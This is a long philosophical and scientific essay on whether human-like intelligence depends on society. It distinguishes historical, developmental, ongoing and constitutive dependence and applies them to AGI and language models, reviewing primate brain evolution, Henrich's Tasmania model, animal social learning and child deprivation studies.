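# Whether human-like intelligence needs a society, and what social arrangements would apply to AGI

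## What it would mean for intelligence to depend on society

Human beings learn to think among other human beings, from whom they get a language, techniques and a sense of which conduct counts as correct. Some philosophers and sociologists infer that a mind outside society is impossible, or at best limited. Others think this is just how humans happened to develop intelligence, and see no reason why a machine would have to develop it the same way. The question matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that humans can do, which several companies are trying to build. If human-like judgement needs a society, a very capable machine with no place in one may lack that judgement.

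Social embeddedness here means taking part in a society's language, practices and relationships, and being answerable to its members. The part about answerability matters. A spy who watches a village through binoculars for ten years may learn a great deal about its customs, but nobody in the village can correct him. Human-like intelligence means intelligence that works and judges as a human's does. In these terms, the standard argument against an asocial AGI runs:

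1. Human-like intelligence includes language, reasoning and moral judgement.
2. Language, reasoning and moral judgement depend on social embeddedness.
3. Therefore an AGI without social embeddedness would lack language, reasoning and moral judgement, and so would lack human-like intelligence.

The conclusion follows if "depend" has the same meaning throughout the argument, but the word has at least four meanings, and the premises don't make clear which one is meant.

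### Four senses of "depend"

An ability has historical dependence on society if it could not have arisen without a society somewhere in its past. For example, a woman alone might teach herself to knit from a printed pattern, but she would hardly have invented needles, spun wool and a notation for stitches in a single lifetime.

Developmental dependence is a stronger relation, in which the individual must itself have grown up or trained among others. For example, a child picks up a regional accent from the people around her and can then live alone for decades without losing it. Ongoing dependence means that the individual must keep taking part in a society to keep the ability, as with slang. An emigrant who comes home after thirty years still speaks the language well, but his slang is thirty years out of date.

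An ability depends constitutively on society when having it partly consists in standing in social relations. A registrar can marry two people by saying certain words, but an actor who says the same words marries nobody, because no authority has appointed him. If someone could make exact physical copies of the knitter, the speaker and the registrar overnight, the copied knitter could knit and the copied speaker would have the accent, but the copied registrar could not marry anyone. Upbringing and practice cause an ability, whereas the registrar's appointment is part of her ability itself.

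The argument has a different conclusion under each sense of dependence. On the historical reading, it shows only that an AGI must have a society somewhere in its past. Every AI system has one because people design it, so this reading rules out nothing that anybody proposes to build. On the developmental reading, an AGI would need something that counts as an upbringing, and the dispute is then about what counts. If the dependence is ongoing, a system might be fully competent when released but lose that competence in isolation. The constitutive reading is the most radical, because no amount of work on the machine itself would be enough unless people also stood in the right relations to it.

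So the argument fails whenever its defender supports the second premise in one sense of "depend" and draws the conclusion in another. Someone who argues that a machine needs companions because the human brain evolved in social groups infers ongoing dependence from historical dependence without giving a reason. The solitary knitter is a counterexample to that inference in general. The three abilities in the first premise may also depend on society in different ways. Reasoning might need a society only in its past, while moral judgement needs one in the present. The argument would then have to be made separately for each ability.

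Another difficulty is that a requirement for human intelligence may not be a requirement for every mind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. Bakshi therefore proposes that a property counts as a requirement only if its absence would stop any system, however it is built, from acquiring and using competences across some non-trivial class of domains. He thinks that general intelligence still has collective preconditions in the transmission of knowledge, institutions and incentives. The test seems right, but with only one clear instance of general intelligence, nobody can apply it by comparing cases, so anyone who claims that a human feature is necessary has to support the claim by argument.

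### Human-like, human-level and general

The standard argument is about human-like intelligence, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to a system that performs as well as a human but works differently. A chess program can beat every living grandmaster without choosing its moves as a grandmaster does. Generality means breadth, so a system could in principle be both general and strong while working nothing like a human mind.

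*Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021) is an interview with Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who models infant learning on computers and robots. Oudeyer argues that minds can't be ranked on one scale, because each intelligence suits the problems of its own niche. Ants survive in climatic and chemical conditions that humans handle badly, so human intelligence would rate poorly by an ant's standards. He prefers the term "human-like intelligence" to AGI because human intelligence, in his opinion, is not general at all. The human niche is distinctive because it consists of other people and a culture that changes so fast that every child has to learn new rules and games. Ants also have a rich social life, but they have no cultural evolution.

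When Eppe asked whether an artificial agent could be intelligent without any social interaction, Oudeyer replied that social interaction is one of the key problems that human intelligence solves, and that some animals with rather poor social lives are extremely intelligent in relation to their own environment. He treats the need for a body the same way. What a mind needs therefore depends on the problems it has to solve. A program that has to settle a quarrel between neighbours, for example, faces far more social problems than one that searches for proofs.

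This supports the standard argument less than it might appear to. A mind that has to cope with a society need not have developed in one, just as a navigator has to cope with the sea without having grown up on it. Oudeyer's point about fast-changing culture gives some support to the idea that intelligence depends on continued contact with society, since a system that didn't learn about the changes would fall behind. But it doesn't by itself show that the system must have had a childhood.

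Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, would place a view like Oudeyer's on the pluralist side of a long disagreement. Pluralists think of intelligence as many capacities, each bound to its context, which no common measure can rank. Realists think of it as one capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree. As an example of realism they give a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

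$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is a set of environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight of that environment. The agent's intelligence $\Upsilon$ is the weighted total. Society has no special place in this measure. Some of the environments involve dealing with other people, and an agent hopeless at all of them loses only their weight. A realist can therefore accept that an asocial machine would be bad at social life and still call it highly intelligent. Pluralists avoid that result, but Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that suits its niche counts as intelligence, calling something intelligent distinguishes it from almost nothing.

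*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that choosing a definition of intelligence also means choosing values. It classes intelligence, like health and well-being, as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. Definitions of AGI differ with the values behind them. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Three of the choices the paper lists directly affect the standard argument.

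One choice is whether to define AGI by outcomes or by human-like processes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, which a definition should not settle in advance. Another choice is whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. Many researchers exclude this and treat intelligence as skill in reaching whatever goals an agent has. The first premise of the standard argument takes the opposite side, since it counts moral judgement as part of human-like intelligence. The remaining choice is whether to attribute intelligence to individuals or to groups. Most tests of AI examine a single system working alone, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machine intelligence with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. If intelligence properly belongs to groups, the question of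 whether a lone mind can be intelligent looks rather different.

AGI, in the sense of a system that can do most human intellectual work, is defined by what it can achieve and across how wide a range of tasks. To conclude from the standard argument that such a system needs a society, one must also assume that most intellectual work requires human-like intelligence. This assumption is plausible for teaching or negotiating but much less so for algebra.

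The British sociologist Harry Collins gives a reason for the extra premise. In *The New Orthodoxy*, he separates building useful devices from two more ambitious aims, reproducing human thought in order to understand it and matching human performance by any means available. A machine with gyroscopes can balance a bicycle, but riding one in traffic requires understanding local conventions, which differ between China and America. Collins argued that the only known way to gain that understanding was to live in the society, so the two ambitious aims become the same for tasks that depend on social embeddedness. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, which counts against this example. His main concern was language, however, and in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) predicted that no machine without a place in lived social life would pass a well-designed Turing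 test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

### Society or the body

People who live in a society also have bodies, so an ability that seems to depend on society may really depend on having a body. Collins argued about this with the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus had accused AI researchers of following a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, in which the body only gets in the way of reason. Douglas Lenat, who was building Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, replied with the case of a woman in a wheelchair.

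Sacks (1987), in *The man who mistook his wife for a hat*, describes Madeleine J., who was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and whose family had looked after her at home all her life. At sixty she could do nothing with her hands, which she called "lumps of dough", and could not recognise objects Sacks placed in them. Yet she spoke eloquently, and Sacks thought her a woman of exceptional intelligence and literacy. She knew books only from listening to talking-books and to other people reading aloud. Lenat concluded that if she could acquire common sense without a working body, a computer could too.

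Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, answered that Madeleine is nothing like a computer. She has feelings, a body with an inside and an outside, and long practice in dealing with people, so she can imagine herself in situations she has only heard about. Those bodily skills and that imagination may be what allows a person to learn common sense from books. Sacks's observations give this some support. Her sense of touch, pain, temperature and movement was intact, but she lacked the habit of exploring. When her nurses, on his advice, began to leave her food slightly out of reach, she eventually stretched out an arm and found a bagel. Within a year or so she was locally known as a sculptor.

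Collins said that he stressed embedding while Dreyfus stressed embodying and had little to say about embedding. That is a bit unfair, since one of Dreyfus's main examples against Lenat is gift-giving, which he takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In some societies, returning an identical object at once insults the giver; the return gift must come later and be different. Dreyfus maintained that people know how to do this without consulting rules because they have grown into the same practices as the recipient, and that a master of the culture can even invent a new kind of gift that others recognise as right. *Background Practices*, a collection of his essays, likewise traces our understanding of things to shared practices into which society draws each person growing up. The two men differed over whether an individual could acquire such understanding through talk alone.

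Collins thought so, and argued from a distinction between the bodies of a species and the body of one member. Humans have a word for chairs because humans in general bend at the knee and sit. An individual who cannot sit can still learn the word from people who can. As evidence, Collins cites tests in which colour-blind people, who had spent their lives among others who talk about colours, answered written questions about colour and were indistinguishable from people with normal colour vision. The tests show that talk can make up for one missing sense in people who already have a human language and a human body. They don't show whether talk could do the same for something with no senses at all, and Evan Selinger, another philosopher, challenged Collins on this point. In a four-part exchange with Selinger and Dreyfus, Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body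 than he had supposed, but insisted that the body Selinger's argument called for was still "vestigial". Dreyfus thought that both had a point, but that Collins still missed the part bodily engagement plays in full understanding.

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, calls his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty". He changed his mind while working through a thought experiment about aliens whose brains might be too unlike ours for us ever to learn their language. He adds that, in retrospect, cats and dogs also show that company is not enough to learn a language, since many grow up in human households with much the same company as a baby and never learn to talk. Madeleine could absorb a language because she had a human brain, and human brains evolved along with upright walking, hands and speech, which computers did not. She also had what Collins calls a generalised body, with a sense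 of up and down and of the pull of gravity. A computer with no robotic parts has no such body. He does not think that anyone has proved such a body necessary, and he complains that those who believe it is never say how much of it could be removed. He allows that if engineers could build a machine that worked like a human brain, immersion in conversation might be enough to socialise it.

Madeleine's case therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a person can have fluent language and a good deal of common sense without ever having walked, seen or used her hands. It does not show that society matters more than the body. She had company all her life, so evidence about going without it would have to come from people with ordinary bodies and very little society. Her case also cannot separate the effects of conversation from those of books, since she had both. Collins's revised position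 has the same structure as the distinction between historical and developmental dependence. Human language depends historically on the bodies of the species, though a particular speaker can learn it with a very untypical body.

### The case of language models

Most present discussion of AGI is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its error is $-\log p$, which is small when $p$ is close to 1. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text that people wrote for one another. Developers then train the model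 further on sample answers, on ratings of its replies by people or other models, and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that runs. After release the parameters usually stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the model's input text. An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps towards a goal, nowadays typically a language model with tools such as a web browser. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers, their users or people at large intend.

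A society is plainly present in this process, in the text and in the ratings, but its presence settles only the historical question. Copying complicates the developmental one. A developer can duplicate a trained model exactly, so if a model does need something like an upbringing, one upbringing would serve for any number of copies. Setting the four kinds of dependence against humans and language models leaves these questions:

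| Kind of dependence | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Did life in groups make human intelligence evolve, or might it have come about some other way? | Present models learn from text that a society produced. Could a comparable system arise without it? |
| Developmental | What can people do who grew up with little company or language? | Can training on text and ratings do the work of growing up among people? |
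| Ongoing | Which abilities fade, or go out of date, when an adult lives in isolation? | Does a model need continued contact with people or other agents to stay competent or to improve? |
| Constitutive | Does thinking about something, or having a duty, partly consist in belonging to a community? | Could a model mean what it says, or be bound by a norm, if no community held it to account? |

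## Whether social life made human intelligence evolve

The brain roughly tripled in size in the human lineage over about four million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and large-headed babies required a disadvantageous change in the female pelvis. An explanation therefore needs a benefit that kept growing as brains grew. According to three hypotheses, that benefit came from social life.

The social brain hypothesis goes back to the British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who argued in the 1970s that a primate's hardest problems come from dealing with its companions. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea under the name of Machiavellian intelligence. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* points out that this social competition can escalate, because animals that outwit their rivals leave more offspring, who then face cleverer rivals. Robin Dunbar used the idea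 to predict that species living in larger or more complicated groups should have larger brains, and especially a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

Michael Tomasello, Esther Herrmann and their colleagues emphasize learning and cooperation. Their cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for sharing goals, plans and experiences, which Tomasello calls shared intentionality. A child with these skills can learn what others in her society already know, so she should outperform other apes on social tasks before she does on any others.

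Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna propose, in their collective brain hypothesis, that much of human cleverness belongs to populations. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, and larger and better-connected populations should accumulate more of it. A population that shrinks or becomes isolated should lose techniques, even if its members are as clever as before. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled how cumulative culture could also affect the evolution of the brain, since a growing stock of knowledge favours brains that can hold more of it.

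### Children and other apes

In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, children aged two and a half and chimpanzees with a mean age of ten did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children did far better than both ape species on social tasks. This result favours the cultural intelligence hypothesis, because the children should have done better on both kinds of task if humans were simply more intelligent in general.

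However, it is less decisive than it looks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of the apes. Apes have considerably larger brains than these monkeys, so the battery may miss much of what a larger brain makes possible. The children had also spent two and a half years among people, and the tests cannot distinguish inherited skills from those learned in that time. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a proposal by Kliesch that would explain the gap partly through learning. On this account, human infants cannot move about for months and so watch their caregivers, while young chimpanzees are mobile enough to explore alone, and both species keep the habits of attention they form then.

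*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* argues that Tomasello's account also fails to explain why our ancestors became more cooperative and the ancestors of chimpanzees did not. Cooperation is useful to humans now, but natural selection does not look ahead, so its present usefulness does not explain this difference.

A comparison of two closely related species avoids some of these problems. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals of both species living under similar conditions and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves to be better at learning alone. But the study compares only one pair of species, and they may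 well differ in more than sociability.

### Brain size and diet

Comparisons across many primate species give the social account less support. Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in 2017 that diet predicted primate brain size better than social life did. *Why big brains?*, a later study of primates and carnivores, similarly found that every best-fitting model for primates included some measure of diet. It also linked whole-brain volume to two measures of sociality.

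Diet is a rival explanation, but it could be linked to brain size for either of two reasons. A fruit-eater may need a good memory for where and when trees ripen, in which case foraging selected for intelligence. Or rich food may supply the energy for a large brain that is useful for something else. The link between group size and brain size is ambiguous too, since a species may need a large brain before it can live in large groups.

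Researchers also disagree partly because they measure different things. Susanne Shultz and Dunbar (2022) pooled 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. Sociality was associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, whereas diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found differences even within the front of the brain. Population density, its measure of social difficulty, mattered about as much as daily travelling distance for the frontal pole, but had no significant effect on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, another region involved in controlling one's own behaviour. Related species also tend to resemble each other whatever their habits, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*,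 Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used methods that estimate the effects of ancestry and adaptation together, and concluded that both diet and sociality matter. That seems to be the most reasonable reading of the current primate evidence.

In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner built a mathematical model of human brain evolution that gave most of the weight to ecological problems, such as getting food, and much less to social ones. González-Forero's later model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage without any direct selection for larger brains. Brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development. The correlation arises when individuals face a challenging environment and also, it seems, have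 cumulative culture. So although the 2018 result seems to count against the social account, the ecological explanation may also require culture.

Nobody can rerun human evolution to test whether social life made intelligence evolve, so *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes expressing each hypothesis as a model of mechanisms and choosing the one whose predicted brain and body sizes best match the data. This is sensible, but a good fit cannot rule out a cause that nobody has yet modeled.

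### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models the collective brain hypothesis for a single skill. Suppose $N$ people are learning to make fishing nets, and each tries to copy the best net-maker. A typical copy is worse than the original by $a$, the copying loss. Learners also make different mistakes, and $b$ measures how widely their results vary. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but occasionally a lucky error or experiment makes someone better, and everyone copies that person next.

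Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of $N$ results from such a curve lies, on average, $b(0.577 + \ln N)$ above the curve's peak. Because the peak itself lies $a$ below the previous best, the best result changes from one generation to the next by the difference between the two amounts. Mean skill $\bar z$ changes at the same rate:

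$$\Delta \bar z = -a + b\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill grows only if the right-hand side is positive, which requires

$$N > e^{\,a/b - 0.577}$$

With $a/b = 7$, this comes to about 616 learners. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the required number by about 2.7. The table covers four values, with skill measured in units of $b$.

| $a/b$ | Learners needed for growth | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
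|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

A fall from 4,000 learners to 800 therefore slows the improvement of easier skills and puts a skill with a ratio of 8 into decline. This happens because there are fewer chances for someone to do better than the master, not because anyone has become less intelligent. Varied mistakes also help skills improve, because if everybody misunderstood the master in the same way, nobody would surpass him.

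### Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain the archaeological record of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

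Some of the difference appears to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at around the same time, though one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, stone tools became slightly finer.

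Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, leaves out children, and assumes that men and women did different work, which gives 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. The table shows that this is enough for a skill with a ratio of 7 to keep improving but too few for one with a ratio of 8, so the model can explain why some tools improved while others disappeared. Henrich also rejects the suggestion that Tasmania's climate made the missing tools useless, since the foragers of Tierra del Fuego had fishing nets, bird snares, bows and sewn clothing in a similar climate further south.

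However, he had no measurements of $a$ or $b$ for any of these tools, and hoped archaeological experiments would supply them. Without such measurements, it is too easy to treat a skill's disappearance as evidence that it was hard to copy.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) use the bone tools to argue this point in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, an easy skill was lost while harder ones survived, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

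They also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill in simulations where learners copy only their parents or only the majority. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, replies that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If a fraction $p$ of learning is from the best and the rest is from parents, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by $p$. This slows change but leaves the threshold the same unless $p$ is zero. The reply adds that foragers often learn from their parents first and later copy someone more successful.

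The reply on parents is right about the equation, but the equation assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lost as much as everyone else, only those who copied the most skilled person would count towards the threshold. If half of learners did so, a skill with a ratio of 7 would need roughly 1,230 learners instead of 616. Population size would still matter, but small populations would have a harder time than Henrich's figures suggest. Henrich and colleagues gave no answer about the bone points in this exchange and left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper.

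Evidence from other societies is mixed too. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. Henrich and colleagues object that census population is the wrong measure, since people also learn from neighbouring groups. This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test where only census data exist.

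The positive results come from societies that produce their own food. Mark Collard, one of the critics, found one himself. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But human brains reached their present size long before anyone farmed. If population size matters mainly among farmers, it may explain a lot about technology but rather little about how human intelligence evolved.

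### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can at least hold the environment constant. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game that involved making arrowheads, a simple task, and a more complex task. Larger groups were less likely to lose the technique for either task and improved both techniques more. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse.

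The dispute is about whether to compare groups or individuals. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimates that a single player had a 0.80 probability of ending the game on the simple task, making arrowheads. If players acted independently, both members of a pair would end there 64% of the time, but all sixteen members of a large group would do so only about 3% of the time. In the experiment, eight of the pairs and one of the groups of sixteen finished with only arrowheads. Individual players were not significantly better at the complex task in larger groups. Large groups kept the complex technique because usually at least one member could do it. This is enough for the collective brain hypothesis, which doesn't require that being in a group make each person cleverer.

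Later experiments suggest that a large population is not enough on its own. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups made more complex virtual artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partially connected. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which newcomers learned to tie complicated knots. Chains in which each newcomer could learn from five people made much more progress than chains in which each learned from one. But when Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked people to build paper planes, the smaller populations improved most. Extra teachers may have helped only with the knots because a knot is hard to work out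 alone, whereas anyone can test a paper plane by throwing it.

### Bees and chimpanzees

If cumulative culture made humans intelligent, it matters whether other animals are capable of it. Some are, on a loose definition. When experimenters repeatedly replaced one bird in each pair of homing pigeons, the pairs found more efficient routes faster than unchanged pairs or birds flying alone. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route. Many researchers therefore reserve the term "cumulative culture" for behaviour that no individual could invent in a lifetime, and hold that only humans can learn such behaviour from each other. Two experiments published in March 2024 tested this claim.

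*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, but no bee opened a box. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from these demonstrators without receiving that reward.

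All five successful observers had watched a bee that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five observers whose demonstrator made two separate pushes succeeded. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing brought the first step closer to the reward, and that an observer following close behind squeezed through too. So the bees may not have needed any special capacity for imitation to learn something they could not discover alone.

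van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, with about 75 balls lying near each machine, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned the skill over the following sessions.

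Each of the 14 had watched at least nine successful attempts, and they learned in an order that followed who had watched whom. But a chimpanzee called Renate saw 406 successes and never succeeded herself. Recordings of hundreds of failed attempts from the first three months were stolen at the university, so evidence of how hard the animals tried rests partly on the researchers' own observations. Another experiment had a negative result, published as *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*.

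These results count against the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to discover alone. They do not show cumulative culture, because humans devised both techniques and taught the first animals, and neither experiment followed improvements over generations. Edwin van Leeuwen says in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* that humans are much more strongly inclined to learn from each other and readily copy actions with no obvious purpose. If so, humans may be distinctive in how much they copy and keep, which would fit the collective brain hypothesis quite well.

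### One species, one route

The case that human intelligence historically depended on society is much stronger for human knowledge than for the human brain. The solitary knitter depends on earlier inventors, whatever the truth about Tasmania. Social life may plausibly have enlarged the brain, but food was probably part of the cause too, and the primate comparisons do not show how much of human brain growth each explains.

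Even if social life fully explained the human brain, intelligence could still arise in other ways. Ravens, whose ancestors split from ours long before primates existed, do about as well as great apes on a similar set of tests, so at least a primate brain is not necessary. But ravens are social too, so they do not show that intelligence can evolve without social life. Solitary animals that solve hard problems, the kind Oudeyer had in mind, would be better evidence. Some AI researchers take the human case as a reason to train artificial agents in groups, but an engineer can copy or design abilities that natural selection had to produce step by step.

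## What people can do who grew up with little society or language

Even if social life played no part in how the human brain evolved, a child might still need other people to develop the abilities it makes possible. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who worked in the 1920s and early 1930s, and Michael Tomasello both thought so, but they disagreed about what other people contribute.

Vygotsky held that "higher mental functions", such as deliberate remembering and reasoning with concepts, appear twice in a child's life, first between people and then within the child. One of his examples is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and her mother takes this as a request and fetches it. After enough repetitions, the baby makes the movement for her mother's benefit, and it becomes smaller, a gesture rather than an attempt to grab. He thought that speech moves inward too. For example,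 a father helping his daughter pack a bag might ask what she will need if it rains. Later she asks herself the question aloud while packing alone, and later still she asks it silently. On this account, a child with nobody to talk to would lack information and also be worse at directing her own thinking.

Tomasello starts from a capacity the child brings with her, shared intentionality. Towards the end of the first year, a baby and an adult begin to look at the same toy, each aware that the other is looking too. Psychologists call this joint attention. Joint goals come next. A toddler can build a tower with a partner, swap roles, and try to bring the partner back if he wanders off. Working on the same thing in different roles teaches her that people can see it differently, and the partners' shared knowledge helps her understand a pointing finger or a new word. By about three, she extends shared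 intentionality from one partner to the group, and objects when a newcomer breaks the rules of a game.

Bolotta and Dumas (2022), in *Social Neuro AI*, cite Tomasello's view but follow the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks that children construct the ability to attribute mental states to others through social interaction rather than inheriting it. Her view is closer to Vygotsky's. A child with affectionate company but no language should get quite far on Tomasello's account, because joint attention needs no words, but on Vygotsky's the lack of conversation should hold her back a great deal.

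### Isolation and institutions

The best-known case of severe isolation is a girl whom researchers called Genie. Los Angeles authorities found her in 1970, when she was thirteen. Her father had kept her shut in a bedroom since she was a toddler, tied her to a potty chair for much of the day, and beaten her for making noise. Over the following years she learned many words and combined them into short strings, but she never acquired normal grammar.

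Besides growing up with little language or company, Genie had gone without adequate food, movement and things to look at, and she had lived in fear. Her father believed that she was already mentally disabled when he shut her away, and nobody had tested her properly before then. An early impairment made worse by cruelty would explain her case nearly as well as developmental dependence does, so the case does not prove that language has to be learned from other people in childhood.

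Orphanages deprive children less severely. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes them as commonly having many children per caregiver, a rigid schedule, and long periods when staff leave the children alone. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomized experiment, began in Romania in April 2001. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and excluded any with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome, or an abnormally small or large head. They drew names from a hat to assign half the children to foster families that the team had found and trained, and the other half to the usual care. Because the assignment was random, undetected impairments should be about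 equally common in both groups.

*Early stress exposure* reports that the foster children made a significantly better cognitive recovery. But *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* notes that at around four years of age they still scored significantly below children who had always lived with their own families. This gap is harder to interpret than the difference between the two groups in the draw, since children whose parents give them up may differ from other children before they enter an institution.

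Early removal seems to have helped most. However, the draw decided which children moved, not their age when they moved, so early and late movers may have differed in other ways. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* mentions that some foster placements broke down and some children in the other group later went to live with families. Comparing the groups as first drawn therefore probably understates how much a stable family helps a child. Later results also come from fewer children. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* reports that 89 of the 136 took a language test at about age 18.

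The trial is good evidence that upbringing affects general cognitive ability. It doesn't show which part of upbringing is responsible, because a foster family provides conversation, affection, play and individual attention together. The children who stayed in institutions did worse on the tests but still developed intelligence, so the effect was a matter of degree.

### Counting without number words

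Some deaf people live among others but have almost no language, because they cannot hear speech and have never learned a sign language. They communicate with their families in gestures they invented, and researchers call them homesigners. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. All four had paid jobs and spent time with hearing friends. They did as well as hearing siblings and friends at rotating shapes in their heads.

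Humans share two number systems with other animals, as Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) explain. One keeps exact track of up to three items, and the other roughly estimates larger quantities. The researchers tested whether homesigners get beyond these systems. The homesigners always held up the right number of fingers for cards showing up to three items. For cards showing more, they were right on only 44% of trials, though usually close, even with as much time as they wanted. One homesigner, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers.

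Spaepen and colleagues also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school, to check whether a lack of schooling explained the homesigners' errors, and two deaf users of American Sign Language, to check whether deafness did. The experimenter instructed the American Sign Language users with the same gestures she used with the homesigners. The percentages below are the share of answers that were correct.

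| Task | Homesigners | Unschooled hearing adults | Deaf signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating more than three items from a brief look | 31% | 34% | 50% |
| Matching a set of up to three items | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching a set of more than three items | 33% | 91% | 94% |

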